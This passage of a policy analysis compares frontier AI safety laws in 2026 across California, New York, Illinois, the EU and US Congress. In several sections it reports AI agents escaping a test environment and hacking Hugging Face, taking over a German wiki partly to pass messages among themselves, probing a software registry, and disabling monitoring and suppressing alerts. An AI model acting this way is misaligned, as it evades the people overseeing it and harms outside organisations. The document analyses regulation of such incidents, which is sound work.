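New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version still contained a general duty, since it banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amendments that replaced most of it with language from SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. NYU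 Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that an audit requirement was also removed, after months of negotiation that industry heavily influenced.

New York added an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and report on them each year. The office's staff are responsible for reading the frameworks, but the act does not require developers to get the office's approval before releasing a model.

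Illinois restored the audit requirement in Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's definitions and thresholds as closely tracking those of California and New York.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
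|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | no | no | yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Illinois auditor will check whether companies "are complying with their own policies" (Fortune, 2026). None of the three states requires a check of whether those policies are good enough.

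A compliance check is still valuable. In the table of invented cases, an auditor with access to the company's records would probably find the test that was not isolated, while an outsider might never hear of it. For the company that promised only "appropriate precautions", the auditor could do little more than report that there was hardly anything to check. Audits also make breaches more likely to be discovered, so specific promises become riskier and a cautious company lawyer has another reason to prefer vague ones.

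### The first year of SB 53

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the law's first prominent test. According to Pho, the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. That sounds perverse for a law about AI that escapes control, but it follows from the definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers only four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and the result is death or injury;
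- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and the result is death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Nobody was reported hurt, and a catastrophic risk requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Only the deception part of the definition could plausibly have applied, and escaping through a flaw in a test environment does not necessarily deceive anybody. A later discovery looks closer to the definition. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

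Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047. It would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours, because its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had yet been injured. It is less clear that OpenAI would have breached the duty of care. The duty to put safeguards in place began when a developer released a model or used it for something other than training or "reasonable evaluation", and the attack happened during testing. A court might have had to decide whether the evaluation was reasonable, much the same question that California's nuisance suit now raises.

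The attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the office was also monitoring whether the wider industry complied with California's laws. Barmann reported that the state sued in November, alleging public nuisance and violations of the Unfair Competition Law. These claims rest on law much older than SB 53 and may cost OpenAI more, because the state wants the company to give up any profits from the practices it complains of, while the penalty for violating its safety framework would be at most $1 million per violation.

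The public cannot yet tell how well incident reporting works. Reports to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from California's public records law, and the office does not have to produce its first anonymised summary until 2027. OpenAI announced the July attack itself, and in August it asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

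### "Trust but verify"

SB 53's defenders don't dispute that it lets developers set their own limits, but they argue that governments don't yet know what better limits would be and will learn this through mandatory disclosure. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which summed up its approach as "trust but verify" and was written by a group of experts Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047.

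*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer on putting SB 53 into practice, makes the case most fully. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench bad policies, while those that wait leave society exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards, because they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence. Officials can then check the companies' claims and write better rules later. This resembles Schuett and colleagues' proposal to move from principles to rules, but it starts with a duty to disclose instead of a duty to be safe.

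John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), a comparison of the three state laws, likewise calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* prefers disclosure to technical requirements or approval before release because disclosure leaves companies room to experiment. These are good reasons to keep detailed testing protocols out of a statute, but weaker reasons not to check whether a framework is adequate, since an official can reject a poor framework without prescribing a better one.

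Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) makes a different criticism, that SB 53 produces only "disclosure of intentions". This is slightly unfair, because developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. But they write the summaries themselves, they can redact trade secrets and security details, and in California no independent auditor has to check them. So far the law has done more to increase disclosure than to help anyone verify it. The Carnegie report accepts much of this. It treats the level of detail in frameworks as something California still has to decide, and it calls for stronger assessment of models and fuller reporting of serious incidents.

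The evidence argument also depends on somebody using the evidence, and California has moved fairly quickly on that. In 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system of independent verification organisations, private bodies that can assess AI models for safety. On November 18, less than 14 months after he signed SB 53, the state published recommendations that it set baseline safety standards itself instead of leaving them to companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The same announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on other companies' platforms. Defenders can fairly say they predicted this sequence. But by the state's own reading, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the best-known of those incidents.

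## The European Union: a general obligation filled in by a code of practice

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". A systemic risk comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and could cause widespread harm, for example to public health, safety or fundamental rights. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois contain no duty to assess and mitigate such risks. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires developers to test their models with state-of-the-art methods, protect them against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

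The article does not specify how far a company has to reduce a risk. A 2025 code of practice supplies much of the missing detail, and technical standards are supposed to supply more. But the code lets each developer set the most important number, the acceptable level of risk.

### The Act, the code and the standards

Article 55 is binding law and has applied since August 2, 2025. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add other models it considers equally capable. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) noted that the EU threshold covered every frontier model at the time.

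The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. The European Commission (2025) published it in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Nine experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted the Safety and Security chapter, which explains how to meet Article 55. A company that signs the code can rely on it to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission then focuses on checking whether the company follows the code, and must take the company's commitments into account if it sets a fine.

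A company that does not sign must still obey Article 55 and demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. The Commission's guidelines suggest that it compare its measures with the code's and explain the differences. British workplace codes put the same burden of proof on employers. Signatories can withdraw at any time, but this burden makes leaving less attractive, because a company that left to escape an awkward commitment would have to justify whatever it did instead.

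Harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would give companies the most protection. If a company follows one, the Commission must assume that it complies on the points the standard covers unless there is evidence that it does not. The code does not create this "presumption of conformity". Companies can rely on the code only until a standard is ready, and they were still relying on it in December 2026.

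The EU has already postponed another part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" AI systems such as recruitment software and medical devices, because the standards that companies needed were not ready. Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026. A package of amendments known as the digital omnibus moved the dates to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. The omnibus did not postpone the enforcement of Article 55. One likely reason is that developers of general-purpose models had already had a code to follow for a year.

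Most of the leading Western developers signed the code. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) listed Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral among the first 26 signatories, and Anthropic also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

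### Working one risk through the code

The Safety and Security chapter sets out a sequence of steps for each model, and most of the steps leave the company a choice.

| Step | What the code requires | What the company chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | consider at least four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | which scenarios to study, and which other risks to add |
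| Set acceptance criteria | define measurable tiers in advance, normally based on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached | where each tier begins, and which tiers are acceptable |
| Evaluate the model | use state-of-the-art tests, normally with independent outside evaluators | the tasks and the number of participants |
| Add a safety margin | allow for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail | the size of the margin |
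| Decide whether to proceed | go ahead only if every systemic risk is acceptable | whether the safeguards are good enough |
| Report | send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, the results and the reasons for going ahead | how to argue its case |

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could help someone without laboratory training produce a dangerous virus. The developer designs a harmless exercise that needs the same skills and defines three tiers by the share of novices who complete it with the model's help: under 20%, from 20% to just under 40%, and 40% or more. It decides that a model in the top tier is unacceptable without much stronger safeguards.

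The developer then tests 100 novices, and 32 succeed. This is below 40%, but with so few participants the true rate could plausibly be slightly above that threshold. Users might also get more out of the model later by finding better prompts or connecting it to specialised software. The code requires a margin for such uncertainty but does not specify its size. Adding five percentage points would bring the result to 37% and keep the model in the middle tier, while adding ten would bring it to 42% and move the model to the top tier.

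In the top tier, the developer has to add safeguards, such as a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses and better protection against theft of the model's weights. Suppose testers still get past the filter in 3 of every 100 attempts. The developer must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it judges that it is, it can release the model and explain its reasoning in a report to the AI Office. Unlike an offshore operator in Britain, it does not have to wait for the regulator to agree.

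A different company could start the top tier at 60%. The same test result would then leave the model in the middle tier with either margin, and the company would still have followed every step.

The code is nevertheless considerably stricter than California's SB 53. A framework that promises only "appropriate precautions" would not satisfy the code, because the tiers have to be measurable. The developer also has to use those tiers to decide whether to release the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that companies define their criteria in advance, so that they cannot adjust how much risk they tolerate just before a release. The code does not fully prevent this, because a signatory can still revise its framework, but it has to record its reasons and send the new version to the AI Office, so at least a regulator sees the change.

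### Objections from both sides

Meta's main objection is that the code contains measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025. He is partly right, because Article 55 requires companies to test their models but does not mention outside evaluators, risk tiers or a report justifying each release. But a company can hardly decide whether it has mitigated a risk enough without some standard to compare it with. A company that prefers another method can also refuse to sign, as Meta did.

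The objection would be stronger if officials also used the code to judge companies that haven't signed it. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". But Article 55 requires a non-signatory to show that it complies with the Act, which is not necessarily the same as complying with the code. If the AI Office treats the two as equivalent, the code is much less voluntary than it appears.

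Safety researchers object that the code leaves too much to companies. CSET points out that each developer decides what level of risk is acceptable. For example, a METR template based on an earlier draft of the code includes sample risk tiers, one of which covers models that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on their own. According to the template, the code does not prescribe this wording, and developers can change it.

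In November 2026, three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell raised a related problem in an open letter to EU leaders. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the letter argues that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations, so the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations. It could check, for example, how much computing power a company used and what its tests found.

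Better verification would catch a developer that reported a 32% success rate when the real result was 45%. It would not affect a developer that honestly reported 45% but had set its top tier to start at 60%. In that case, the AI Office would have to challenge where the tier starts.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, as planned, the AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. If a developer offers to take particular measures, the Commission can make that offer binding, much like an FTC consent order.

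The AI Office could therefore act against the developer with the 60% tier. A developer that has not signed the code has to prove that its methods are adequate. But before the AI Office can overrule a company's judgement about a particular model and require stronger safeguards for a systemic risk, it needs an evaluation that raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff.

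Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and hear the company's side. It can also fine a company for withholding information, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. These failures are much easier to prove than a failure to mitigate a systemic risk.

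On August 24 the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports that companies with the most capable models received extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

The AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their models hacked other organisations. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Office had asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. By early December, the Commission had not announced a fine or an order to withdraw a model.

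Political pressure could affect how far the Commission goes in enforcing the AI Act. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* describes the Trump administration's growing criticism of EU digital rules. Before enforcement began, researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve".

### What counts as a serious incident

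The duty to report serious incidents might seem the easiest part of Article 55 to enforce, since a regulator only has to check whether a report arrived. In practice, the AI Office first has to establish that the incident was serious. The Act's definition covers four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violation of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
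- serious harm to property or the environment.

An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers does not necessarily cause any of these. Under Commission guidance, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that the guidance is not binding. The code sets reporting deadlines for its signatories, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that no deadline clearly applies when a model misbehaves without causing measurable harm.

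Three incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026 tested the definition. The first two became public in September, when outside researchers revealed them.

| Incident | What happened | Formal report to the AI Office? |
|---|---|---|
| German wiki, spring | agents took over a dormant website for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, partly to pass messages to one another | accounts conflict |
| RubyGems, May | agents used an online software registry and, according to the researchers, tried to exploit a security flaw | no |
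| Hugging Face, July | agents escaped a test and hacked the company's systems | yes |

The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on September 18. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted attack. OpenAI may have had nothing to report if its account is right. Even if the researchers are right, whether OpenAI had to report the attempted attack depends on how serious such an attempt must be to require a report.

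Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Eleven days earlier, however, The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) had cited Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that the Commission had received a report from OpenAI. The Next Web, citing Reuters, also says that Regnier confirmed receiving it. His statement is the better evidence, but he would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the incident "without undue delay".

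Lawyers disagree about whether even the Hugging Face incident, the most serious of the three, had to be reported. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report it but that the duty may not cover similar incidents in the future. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably did not cover it. OpenAI chose to notify the AI Office, so the disagreement mattered little in that case.

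It is also unclear how the Act applies to models that a company has not released. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, but Article 55 requires developers to address risks that "may stem from the development" of their models. A court could read the two provisions together in more than one way. The question matters because a company usually tests a model's most dangerous abilities before release. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that it never released.

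This vagueness favours a company that prefers to disclose little. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, since the only incident it clearly reported was the worst one. To fine OpenAI for not reporting a lesser incident, the AI Office would first have to win an argument over what "serious" means. Regulators also lose information about near misses.

Schuett and colleagues argued that specific limits work well for reporting in general, and one would work well here. The rule could require a developer to notify the AI Office within five days of learning that one of its models had entered an outside computer system without permission, even if the model was not on the market and nobody was harmed. An inspector could check compliance by comparing the company's logs with its reports. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission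 has stated that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes reporting somewhat less risky.

A clearer rule would not help when the company fails to notice the incident. Outside researchers discovered what the agents were doing on the German wiki, and according to The Next Web, none of the monitoring in place had caught it. Developers would therefore also need a duty to monitor their agents. That duty is harder to write as a specific limit because the right monitoring methods change with the models.

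According to Uuk, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November. It asked how they had changed their safety practices, where incidents had affected the EU, and how many incidents there had been.

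## The duty of care negotiated in the US Senate in 2026

In September 2026, three US senators negotiated a bill that would have put a duty of care on frontier developers and let the federal government block the release of an unsafe model. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the lead Democrat in the talks. The talks stalled within the month, and the senators had not published the bill's text by early December. The Trump administration had already forced two models offline and delayed a third, without publishing the criteria it used.

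### What the senators discussed

Most of what is known about the proposal comes from unnamed Senate aides and lobbyists. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, that the proposal would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The government could block a release it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, such as help with nuclear or biological weapons.

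A second Reuters story, carried in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), described powers for the commerce secretary to request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and to send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable".

| | Reported terms | Unknown without a text |
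|---|---|---|
| Coverage | models with the most advanced capabilities | the threshold, and whether it includes models that a company uses only internally |
| Duty | design products to prevent catastrophic risks | how large a catastrophe, how much prevention, and the penalty for a breach |
| Proof | the secretary may request it | when, in what form, and who loses if the evidence is unclear |
| Blocking a release | the government may do so, subject to challenge in court | on what grounds, and whether the model stays off the market during the case |
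| State laws | no enforcement for certain risks | which laws, and whether injured people could still sue |

The secretary could apparently have asked for proof at any time, whereas California's SB 1047 would have allowed penalties only after harm or an imminent threat. But nothing in the reports suggests that developers would have had to submit anything until the secretary asked, while British offshore operators have to submit a safety case without being asked. If the secretary had seldom asked, developers would have owed little more than they already do under negligence law, and would have had fewer state laws to obey.

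### One release under the duty

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is very good at hacking. In the developer's own tests, the model breaks into 6 of 20 simulated power company networks without human help. The developer plans to release it to the public in four weeks, with a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks.

The commerce secretary asks the company for proof that it took reasonable steps, and the company sends its test results. The secretary then sends auditors, who give the model better tools, and it breaks into 11 of the 20 networks. The auditors want the company to limit the model to verified network defenders for three months, so that defenders can repair flaws before attackers look for them. The company says it would lose $300 million in revenue.

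Both sides agree that a successful attack on the grid would do $20 billion of damage. They disagree about how much the delay would reduce the probability of one.

| Whose estimate | Reduction in probability | Expected loss avoided | Skipping the $300 million delay is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 0.5 percentage points | $100 million | reasonable |
| Neither | 1.5 percentage points | $300 million | the break-even point |
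| The government's auditors | 3 percentage points | $600 million | careless |

The secretary blocks the release and the company sues. If "reasonable" means what it means in negligence law, the judge has to decide whether the true figure is above or below 1.5 points, and in a close case the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The secretary's power to request proof suggests the company would have it, but someone who challenges a government order in court normally has to show the order was unlawful.

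The judge might not have to choose between the estimates. American courts often ask only whether an agency considered the evidence and explained its decision, and the secretary would probably pass that test by relying on the auditors. Congress could instead tell judges to decide the question for themselves. That would protect companies better, but it would leave the hardest technical judgement to the judge, who has the least technical knowledge of anyone in the case.

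Timing could matter more than either rule. If the case takes six months and the block stays in force, the company loses more than the three months the government asked for, even if it wins. If the judge suspends the block, attackers get the model, and a later ruling for the government achieves little. Most companies would probably accept the three-month delay, so they and the government would settle what "reasonable" means in private negotiations, as happens with FTC consent orders.

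A specific limit would make this case easy to decide. For example, the law could require a three-month restricted release for any model that broke into more than a quarter of a standard set of networks, and both test results are above that threshold.

The power to block a release also comes too late to prevent some dangers. For example, the models that attacked Hugging Face in July were still in testing. A duty to design products safely might cover a company's test environment, but this is unclear without the missing text.

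### Who would run the tests

The auditors in the example got a more alarming result than the company did, so the choice of tester could decide whether a model is released. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described this choice as the main fight in the talks. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help develop biological or nuclear weapons. Cruz talked more about courts and state laws, and wanted a role for "independent judges" and a federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork" of those laws, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

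Cantwell, who was not part of Thune's negotiations, published her own six-point framework on October 7. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, would set safety standards for frontier models and update them as risks change. The government and third parties would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers met the federal standards. Developers would have to disclose risks publicly and report serious failures, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction.

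A committee aide suggested dividing the tests by subject. National security experts would test for help with biological or nuclear weapons, and third parties might test whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. This division seems sensible. Much of the knowledge needed to judge a model's advice on nuclear weapons is classified, so a private tester may be unable to tell whether the advice would work, while outside researchers discovered what OpenAI's agents were doing on the German wiki. But third parties are less reliable if the developer chooses and pays them, and the government's testing centre was very small in 2026.

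Cantwell's auditors would check a developer against a federal standard, while those in Illinois will check it against its own promises. That is a large improvement if the standard is specific. The framework specifies only "proportionate safeguards", so NIST would have to decide how much is enough. Cantwell also left enforcement open, and the aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties. Earlier in 2026, Cantwell co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards.

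### Why the talks stalled

Cruz cancelled a committee vote on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, the negotiators were disagreeing again about how far it should go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026).

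They had little time to settle their differences. Before the midterm elections on November 3, the House planned to meet for only one week and the Senate for three. According to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), the chance of passing anything before the election had almost gone by September 16. Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed the standstill at the end of the month. Cruz said "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement", and that any committee vote would have to wait for the session between the election and January (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold, 2026).

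President Trump also gave the senators little reason to compromise. On September 14 he said existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign a bill. Other Republicans were more open to one. Thune said the same day that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without harming America's position in the AI race.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried a faster route with a separate bill to create an AI Safety Board. The bill provided for 45 days of access to a model before its release. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican objection blocked the bill and that Warner promised to keep trying. It was one of two AI safety bills that Republican senators stopped from passing quickly in September. The Senate's fast procedure needs the consent of every senator, so the defeat is weak evidence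 of how an ordinary vote would have gone.

The three senators' proposal had shown no visible sign of revival by December 4, when Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress. Their count included the House's FRONTIER Act but not the senators' bill. The senators had planned to override stronger state laws, which none of the three bills would do. Hashim and colleagues also expected Democrats to take control of Congress in January, which would put Cantwell in line to chair the committee.

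### The accord of September 29

On the day news of the Senate standstill broke, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, teams to oversee safety, independent external auditors and an independent committee to review the findings, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" earlier that month.

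The accord originally had no deadlines. After a meeting with the companies, the White House published some on December 3, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- By December 31, 2026, each company forms an internal safety team, hires an external auditor and announces a timetable for technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each company has minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

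An outsider can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. But the accord sets no date for the auditor to finish, and the "minimum" standards are internal. The auditor will therefore probably do a compliance check like the one Illinois requires from 2028, but sooner and without a legal requirement. A company that falsely told the public it had kept these promises could still face a deception suit, like the one California has brought against OpenAI.

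### Releases held back on unpublished criteria

Trump's position that existing powers were enough partly reflected what his administration was already doing. On June 2 he signed an executive order on advanced AI (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days with a new model before sharing it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The National Security Agency runs the tests against classified benchmarks (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models.

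Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Officials worried about the models' hacking abilities. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied with the order.

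The legal basis was export control law, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. According to HEAL Security, the department had never used this power against a commercially available AI model. The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Anthropic said the order cited "national security authorities".

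For the next model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the administration made a request instead of issuing an order. On June 26, OpenAI limited the model to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

Also on June 26, the government let Anthropic provide Mythos to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, but Fable, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, stayed offline. The government may have had a good reason to allow only Mythos, since a vetted group can use a dangerous tool more safely than the general public can use a weaker one. Without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell whether that was the reason.

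Just Security argued in another article that the administration could not lawfully require approval before release without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt. But courts can do so only if somebody sues. OpenAI had no order to challenge because it had agreed to a request, and it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, therefore calls the system voluntary "in name only." *What Should Be Done* (2026), a June 26 post from FAI, another think tank, likewise described it as involuntary licensing in practice.

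The companies objected to the process more than to the power. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (EINPresswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)). OpenAI did not want customer-by-customer approval to become "the long-term default". Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, disputed the decision on its merits. He reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and said he found no risk that other public models did not also pose. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the approvals "almost vibes-based" (quoted by PYMNTS).

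The action against Mythos may still have been legitimate. The Center for American Progress accepts this and says another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review. There is also a good case for keeping the test questions secret, so that developers can't train models to pass them. But that doesn't justify hiding which models the rules cover, who makes the decision or how a company can appeal.

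The administration finished the voluntary framework in August and kept it secret. On September 1 the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for a copy, the names of the participating companies and information on the framework's legal authority (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the range of models it covers among the things the public did not know.

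The senators' duty of care would have improved on this arrangement, even with "reasonable" left undefined. A company whose release the government had blocked could have gone to court and made officials defend the decision. The proposal would have done less for a company in OpenAI's position, which might still have preferred to accept an informal request.

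## The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill: who judges whether safety measures are adequate

On July 23, 2026, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in the House (Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would make the largest AI companies hire a licensed outside body to judge whether their safety measures are good enough, which no American state requires. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. That draft also relies on outside evaluators, but they would certify themselves, and officials would have to persuade a court before stopping a dangerous model.

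### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a discussion draft on June 4. That draft gave CAISI a central role in evaluating models and overseeing independent verification, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. The July bill gives the oversight to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one before.

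| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations | publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years | publish a safety framework and follow it; hire a compliance auditor every year |
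| Very large | had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same period | hire a licensed body to assess whether the safety measures are adequate |

The spending test covers companies that California's law does not. A developer that has spent $3 billion on AI but earned only $100 million would be a large developer under this bill, while California requires revenue above $500 million in a single year. The Under Secretary can raise the thresholds but not lower them. This is a weakness because, as training methods become more efficient, a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations could become as dangerous as today's models above that threshold. Only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

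The bill also counts any loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. So OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face, which California said fell outside its own law.

### The compliance check and the adequacy check

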